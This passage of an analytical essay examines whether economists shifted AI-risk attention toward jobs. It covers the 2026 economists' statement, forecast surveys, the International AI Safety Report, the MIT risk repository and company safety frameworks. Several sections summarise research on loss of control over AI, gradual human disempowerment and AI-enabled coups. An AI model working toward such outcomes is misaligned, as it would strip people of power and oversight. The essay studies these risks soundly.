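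The council's membership is public, and the organizers of a 2026 statement on AI listed Korinek as "currently on leave at Anthropic". These disclosures give readers a reason to be careful, but readers still can't tell from them which claims to doubt. An AI company benefits when respected economists treat transformative AI as likely, because investors are paying for that prospect. It might also benefit if economists recommended compensating workers instead of restricting the technology.

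The published work doesn't look like advertising. In Restrepo's chapter, labor's share of income falls to zero, and Korinek and Lockwood favor eventually taxing AI capital itself. Korinek was on the council when he objected to executives choosing the level of risk for everyone. Anyone can check Restrepo's proof, whoever he advises. Outside money could still influence which questions he and others study, and that is harder to check.

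Data are probably a bigger problem than opinions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. One uses records of conversations with Claude, another uses records from Microsoft's Copilot, and a third uses ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness. The measures based on what AI could do in theory show higher exposure than those based on actual use, and all five differ most on the jobs people worry about, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Economists need the companies' logs to learn what workers actually do with AI, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis without them.

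### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released a public statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later, the total was approaching 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

According to the four-sentence statement, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. This could bring risks, including large-scale job displacement, and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, governments and technology companies to start studying the economics of AI at once, and to set up rules and incentives that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits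 society".

The statement names only one risk, job displacement, and recommends no particular policy. Its signers include Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Cowen on the right, and former officials such as Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Stiglitz and Bernanke among the laureates. Axios noted that the organizers got such broad agreement by keeping the text tight and vague. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) that people should make democratic choices about AI and not leave most citizens' fate to market forces.

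People in the AI industry signed too. Lichtenberg reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were on the list, and the law firm CMS (2026) noted that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt were as well. So concern about AI's economic effects is not confined to the industry's critics. But these signatories were calling for someone to steer AI when they were the people best placed to do it, and signing committed them to nothing.

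Acemoglu was the most surprising signatory, because he had estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in ten years. He later explained that the organizers had approached him, that he could not have signed their first version, and that he had helped revise it. He liked the ending most. He has argued for more than a decade that AI should complement workers, and he called the industry's pursuit of AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He could sign without expecting a second Industrial Revolution, since the text only says that one could happen. Lichtenberg added that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption.

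The economics blogger Noah Smith refused to sign. In his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he objected that the statement did not say what to do, and that if the organizers later published a list of policies, people would associate him with it even if he never signed it. He thinks steering is a bad idea, and he suspected that the passage about it was included to get Acemoglu's signature.

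One problem with steering technology toward helping workers is that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will help or replace them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected the technology to make radiologists unnecessary within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed. The other problem is that somebody has to do the steering, and Smith imagined a panel of experts rewarding some inventions and punishing others almost at random. He also pointed out that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. He did think AI was a severe security threat that called for action.

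John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act on AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

Andrew McAfee was the critic closest to the organizers, as Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author and co-founder of Workhelix, a company that helps businesses understand how AI is changing them. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agreed that AI would probably become radically more powerful but doubted that it would transform the economy by 2030. He also disliked that the statement mentioned risks before benefits. His rewritten version keeps the call to understand the economics but replaces steering with building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings.

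McAfee's edit shows how narrow the disagreement is. He and the organizers both want preparation, but they differ about whether to influence the technology before its effects are visible. Smith's example of radiologists is a good argument against trying. The best reply is Korinek's point that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. That speed matters more for institutions that take time to build than for steering the technology. If a government waited until wages began to fall before starting a public fund that bought 1% of the country's capital each year, and the fall took five years, the fund would own only 5% when it ended. Cochrane's warning about acting in ignorance applies much less to such a fund than to a panel choosing which AI systems companies may build, because the fund would still pay citizens an income if AI turned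 out to be ordinary.

UVA Darden (2026), Korinek's business school, presented the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate about how fast and how far AI will change the economy, rather than as a consensus.

### What economists expect

Signatures don't show how likely economists think a transformation is, because "may" and "could" fit almost any probability. Survey questions are more precise, and most surveys find economists uncertain about jobs and fairly calm about the economy as a whole.

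Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, asked more than 100 American economists and labor experts about the year ahead. Of these, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The panel's average forecast for unemployment rose only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027, so even the pessimists mostly expect a small effect.

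In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal published predictions from 16 economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). According to the abstract of Furman's article (2026), in the same source, polls show that Americans are more anxious than excited about AI.

The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls a panel of prominent American economists. Its *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that the panel was rather unsure whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. The comments explain some of the doubt. Oliver Hart of Harvard expected serious dislocation but thought people would find other jobs. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. Erik Hurst of Chicago and James Stock of Harvard thought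 displaced workers would tend to leave the labor force. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so unemployment could stay low despite a good deal of displacement.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Some of the economists work on AI or technological change and others are simply eminent, so the sample is better informed about AI than the profession as a whole.

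Each respondent read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and said how likely each was to fit best. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of freelance coding jobs lasting a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all coding jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, runs businesses as well as a good chief executive and does years of research in months or days. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

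Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%. Yet their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, compared with about 1.7% in official and private long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the reasons they gave for not expecting faster growth, including slow adoption, an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers.

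Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. At 3.5%, the economy would be about 2.4 times as large after 25 years, compared with about 700 times at the 30% a year that Davidson took as his threshold. So the typical economist disagrees with the growth models about what very capable AI would do, as well as about whether it will arrive soon. Bottlenecks could justify the lower forecasts, but AI that can do most physical and cognitive work would remove many of the bottlenecks the respondents named. Their forecasts may rest as much on habit as on theory, since several noted that no rich economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

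The expected effects on work and wealth were larger. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and AI accounts for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households owns 80% of national wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

The survey also helps justify the Stanford conference's unusual instruction that authors assume the technology and argue about its consequences. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different rates of technical progress. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy once it existed. Suppose two economists both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 30% chance and the other 5%. Their overall forecasts differ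 by a quarter of a point. If both give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 10%, their forecasts differ by about one point.

Economists and the public favor different remedies for job losses from automation. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for people in jobs at high risk of automation, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public was much more supportive of a basic income (47.9%) and a job guarantee (57.1%). Retraining requires other jobs for people to train for, so it suits economists' modest forecasts better than a world where machines can do every job. The economists expected retraining to bring an extra 2.76 million Americans into the labor force by 2030 if AI progress was rapid, and they gave it a 10% chance of becoming policy.

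## Whether economists changed which risks get attention

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement that economists released in July 2026 mentions job displacement but not extinction. A reader of only these two texts might think that economists had shifted the discussion of AI risk from extinction to wages.

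Two statements by different groups can't establish that economists changed which risks get attention, and nobody can observe how the discussion would have gone without them. But if economists put jobs and market power on the agenda, those subjects should have entered official lists of AI risks after economists took up transformative AI. The lists should contain arguments that economists worked out, and economists should have helped write them. People who already worried about AI may also have paid economists to study it, in which case the economists' work would be partly a result of the concern.

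### Three editions of one report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio has chaired all three editions of the resulting report, so they are a good record of how official priorities changed.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024) already had separate sections on labor markets and market concentration. Its highlights mention large-scale effects on labor markets in the same sentence as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. It appeared in May 2024, six months before Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal published their research agenda and 16 months before the Stanford conference, so both subjects were on the official list of risks before the economics of transformative AI had become an organized field.

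The full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the same six "systemic" risks, which also included the environment, privacy, copyright and the gap between countries in AI research. The third edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has only two, labor markets and human autonomy. The tables of contents show roughly how much space each subject received.

| Edition | Labor markets | Market concentration | Loss of control | All risks |
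|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | 3 pages (11%) | 1–2 pages | 3 pages (11%) | 27 pages |
| Bengio, January 2025 | 9 pages (9%) | 5 pages (5%) | 10 pages (10%) | 96 pages |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 5 pages (10%) | no section | 8 pages (15%) | 52 pages |

Labor markets have taken up about a tenth of the pages on risk every time, while the share for loss of control has grown. If economists had drawn attention away from misalignment, the share for loss of control should have shrunk. Page counts are a crude measure, and a change from 11% to 15% could reflect an editor's preferences, but they show no sign that coverage of jobs displaced coverage of loss of control.

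The 2026 edition is shorter because its writers limited it to "emerging" risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the section on market concentration, a subject economists know well. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews AI's effects on labor markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power, but it has no section on the last of these.

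Economists took part in all three editions, but in small numbers. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund was a senior adviser to the first two. Acemoglu joined for the second and is one of 24 senior advisers to the third. Autor, Korinek and the Toronto economist Kevin Bryan were informal reviewers of the third. Sam Manning, who co-wrote a chapter of the NBER volume, was in the writing group for the last two. The contributor lists do not show whose comments changed the text, and most of the people on them work on computer science or AI policy.

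### What the 2026 edition says about work

Economists' influence is easier to see in how the 2026 edition discusses jobs than in its choice to discuss them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could do or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. They explain that economists disagree about future wages largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. These conditions determine wages in the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo. The possible remedies Bengio and colleagues mention include developing AI that creates new tasks for workers, which Acemoglu has long advocated.

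The evidence economists collected is mixed. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. The summary of the 2026 edition reports these results and is more measured about jobs than the 2024 highlights. This is partly because the 2024 warning was about the future, but the economists' data also seem to have made the official account more cautious.

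The section on work notes that income may move from workers to the owners of capital, and that rich countries may gain more than poor ones. It does not discuss the last step of the structural argument, which is that citizens could lose influence over governments that no longer need their work.

That is surprising, because the writing group included several people who had made this argument or a related one. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had co-written the paper on AI-enabled coups, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had her own theory of accumulating risks. A footnote limits the section on loss of control to "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human control, and points to the section on autonomy for some scenarios similar to "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI.

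The section on autonomy is mostly about psychology. In one study, clinicians who had used AI support for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings matter, but losing a skill is a different problem from living under a government that no longer needs its citizens. The official account of AI risk in 2026 therefore included the economists' question about wages but left out the political consequence that alignment researchers had drawn from it.

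### A catalog of 1,725 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keep a database of risks taken from other people's lists. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts these risks into categories, two of which match the economic argument closely. The "power centralization" category covers a few powerful organizations monopolizing the most valuable AI, and governments using AI for censorship and surveillance until checks and balances weaken. The other covers inequality and worse jobs, including the risk that employers exploit workers by threatening to replace them.

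ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported in 2024 that socioeconomic and environmental harms were among the risks covered most often in the lists the database compiled. Those lists were older than the database, so economic harms were a common worry well before economists organized their own conference on transformative AI.

A December 2025 update added nine lists and about 200 categories to the database (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). By March 2026, it contained 1,725 risks from 74 lists (Slattery, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). This growth does not show that priorities changed. If labor-market risks had made up 10% of both 800 entries and 1,725 entries, their number would have risen from 80 to about 172 with no change in emphasis.

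The catalog also has trouble representing what economists contributed, which is an argument about how one harm leads to another. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a third category, the loss of human agency, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and may end up feeling disempowered. Lost wages, concentrated power and lost agency have separate entries, and the list has no place for the connections between them.

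Surveys that borrow these categories have the same limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged risks from such a list and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Power centralization and inequality are separate items, although the definition of power centralization includes greater inequality. An expert who thinks unemployment matters mainly because it would weaken citizens has no single item to choose.

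### What AI companies set thresholds for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. At the end of that year, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for automated AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had one for hacking, and Google DeepMind had one for harmful manipulation. None of the three had a threshold for unemployment, market share or labor's share of income.

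OpenAI's framework comes closest to an economic limit in its definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. American workers receive roughly 60% of a $30 trillion economy, so a 2% fall in their pay would cost them about $360 billion a year. But OpenAI applies the definition to the dangerous abilities it tracks, such as hacking, and does not treat lower wages as a danger in themselves. Some of the money workers lost would go to customers or shareholders, so the net damage to the economy would be smaller.

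Anthropic's threshold for AI research looked more like something from a labor economist's model. It would be met if AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely at the company. An economist would ask what happens to the researcher's wage, but Anthropic treated this ability as a sign that AI progress might speed up beyond what its safeguards could handle.

The absence of economic thresholds does not prove that economists persuaded nobody. A company can test a model for knowledge of dangerous viruses before releasing it, but job losses depend on how thousands of other businesses use many models. A single developer is badly placed to prevent them, as Shah and colleagues argued about structural risks in general. The frameworks do show that the companies' most concrete commitments are still about dangerous abilities and AI that speeds up AI research.

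### Who supplied the argument about disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the most influential argument that people would lose power if they lost their work. Its six authors worked at Charles University in Prague, Telic Research, Mila, the University of Toronto, the forecasting site Metaculus, the AI Objectives Institute and ARIA, a British government research funder. Most come from machine learning or alignment research and none listed an economics department as an affiliation, though their sources are more varied.

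| Part of the argument | Earlier work that Kulveit and colleagues cite | Field |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers instead of helping them | Korinek and Stiglitz | economics |
| Wages rise, then collapse | Korinek and Suh | economics |
| States respond to people they depend on | Tilly; Levi | sociology; political science |
| Cultures that badly harm their members tend to die out | Boyd and Richerson | anthropology; ecology |
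| Competition makes companies hand control to AI | Critch and Russell | AI research |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz at least five times and base a graph of rising and then collapsing wages on Korinek and Suh's simulations. They say their paper generalizes earlier work that examined one part of society at a time. Economists clearly supplied the account of how workers lose their income. The link from income to political rights came from Tilly and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and obey laws mostly without coercion.

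The alarm came mainly from outside economics, and much of it was older than the economists' work. In 2002 Bostrom listed the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition as one way humanity could lose its future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2019 that machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by helping institutions pursue whatever they can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another because dealing with people is slower, and that eventually no longer need human workers or customers. Critch later estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to AGI and die out as a result.

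None of these warnings needed a model of wages, so people would probably have raised the alarm about gradual loss of control without economists. The economic models made one part of that alarm much more precise by specifying when wages fall and why growth can continue while workers' share of income disappears. Without these models, the claim that machines would make people economically irrelevant would have been easier to dismiss, since earlier machines mostly raised wages.

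Some economists had reached alarming conclusions themselves, though. By 2018 Korinek and Stiglitz had considered a future in which machines multiply until basic necessities become too expensive for people, who are then too weak to defend their property rights. Seven years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* described a similar outcome, which it called absolute disempowerment, as one of its most frightening conclusions. But the 2018 chapter was about income distribution, and most people worried about extinction were thinking of sudden takeovers.

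Citations are also better evidence that writers on AI risk used economics than that they engaged with it deeply. Jedlička thinks that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh draw on economics, sociology and political science only superficially, and so make technology seem to determine the outcome by itself. If he is right, economists supplied some useful results without much changing how writers on AI risk think about society.

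### Who paid whom

Much of the early funding for the economics of transformative AI came from people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, the main example, funded AI safety for years before it turned to the economics of explosive growth. At least at first, concern about AI did more to create this field than the reverse.

Still, the economists did more than repeat the funder's beliefs. Benjamin Jones and Korinek both challenged Davidson's report, and Korinek's objections gave a funder interested in growth more reason to think about distribution. But Dafoe's 2018 agenda had already raised distribution, so the subject was familiar to people in the field.

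The career advice organization 80,000 Hours also took up these risks. In 2025 it published a guide to gradual disempowerment as a problem its readers might work on, and that December it added one on extreme power concentration, written by Hadshar. Both guides appeared within a year of the papers that popularized their subjects. Most of the people they relied on were AI risk researchers, which suggests that economists affected career advice indirectly, through other people's use of their models.

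### Other explanations

Concern about jobs could also have grown because AI improved. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Better systems give economists more reason to study automation and alignment researchers more reason to fear losing control, so progress could explain why both subjects got more attention at once. Measured job losses explain much less, because people were mostly reacting to what they expected AI to do. The Decoder noted in July 2026 that no study had found a significant effect on the labor market as a whole. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that the United States had about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected three years after ChatGPT's release, but an earlier study found that the trouble for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before the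 release.

Heads of AI companies warned about jobs before economists organized. In May 2025, four months before the Stanford conference, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A warning from the head of an AI company reaches far more people than a working paper. By the following summer, some of these warnings had softened. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it destroyed, and that Amodei was describing automation more as a way to raise productivity than as a threat to jobs. Within days of Altman's remark, the economists published their statement, signed by more than 200 people. Company leaders may have made the subject prominent, but their warnings can't explain why so many people signed just as those warnings were fading.

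People worry about losing their jobs without economists prompting them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of AI harms from comments on Reddit and compares it with MIT's categories. The comments covered job displacement, biased hiring software and the treatment of gig workers, but not the concentration of power. Reddit users are not a representative sample, but public worry could explain why officials discuss jobs. Specialists probably began to discuss political leverage because of their own arguments.

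AI companies might also prefer to talk about jobs because this moves responsibility away from them. Governments deal with unemployment through taxes, benefits and training, whereas a product that might escape human control is a reason to restrict the company that makes it. The signatures offer some support for this suspicion, since The Decoder lists Jeff Dean of Google and Noam Brown and Sarah Friar of OpenAI among the signers, and the statement contained no specific demands of their employers. But two chief executives played down unemployment the same summer, which would be odd if companies wanted to use it as a distraction. Unemployment is bad publicity for them too. The companies have also committed in their frameworks to testing for the dangers that a distraction would be meant to hide.

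### Did attention move or grow?

Attention to jobs can increase without attention to misalignment falling. If 10 of 100 researchers study labor markets and the field grows until 30 of 200 do, their share rises from 10% to 15%, but the number working on everything else also rises, from 90 to 170. Nobody has published a count like this for AI risk, so the evidence comes from particular documents and people.

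Bengio added a concern about AI's economic effects without dropping his earlier concern about extinction. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, has chaired three reports that cover both loss of control and labor markets, and signed the economists' statement in 2026. In a comment reported by the Associated Press (2026), he called it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies. Cunningham, who helped organize the economists' statement, also studies whether AI could speed up its own development.

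The best evidence of a narrower focus is that the NBER volume has only one chapter on extinction. But most of its contributors had not worked on misalignment before, so they could not have abandoned it. The volume would have drawn attention away from misalignment only if funders or readers chose it over work on that subject, and there is no sign that they did.

News coverage may be different, because a short article has room for only one or two dangers. The Associated Press report on the July statement opened with the risk that AI could put many people out of work, and it did not mention loss of control. Two weeks later, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" dealt with the automation of AI development. The two concerns are connected, because systems that can do AI research would replace some of the most highly paid workers first. They could also speed up growth and leave people less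 time to check whether each new system is safe.
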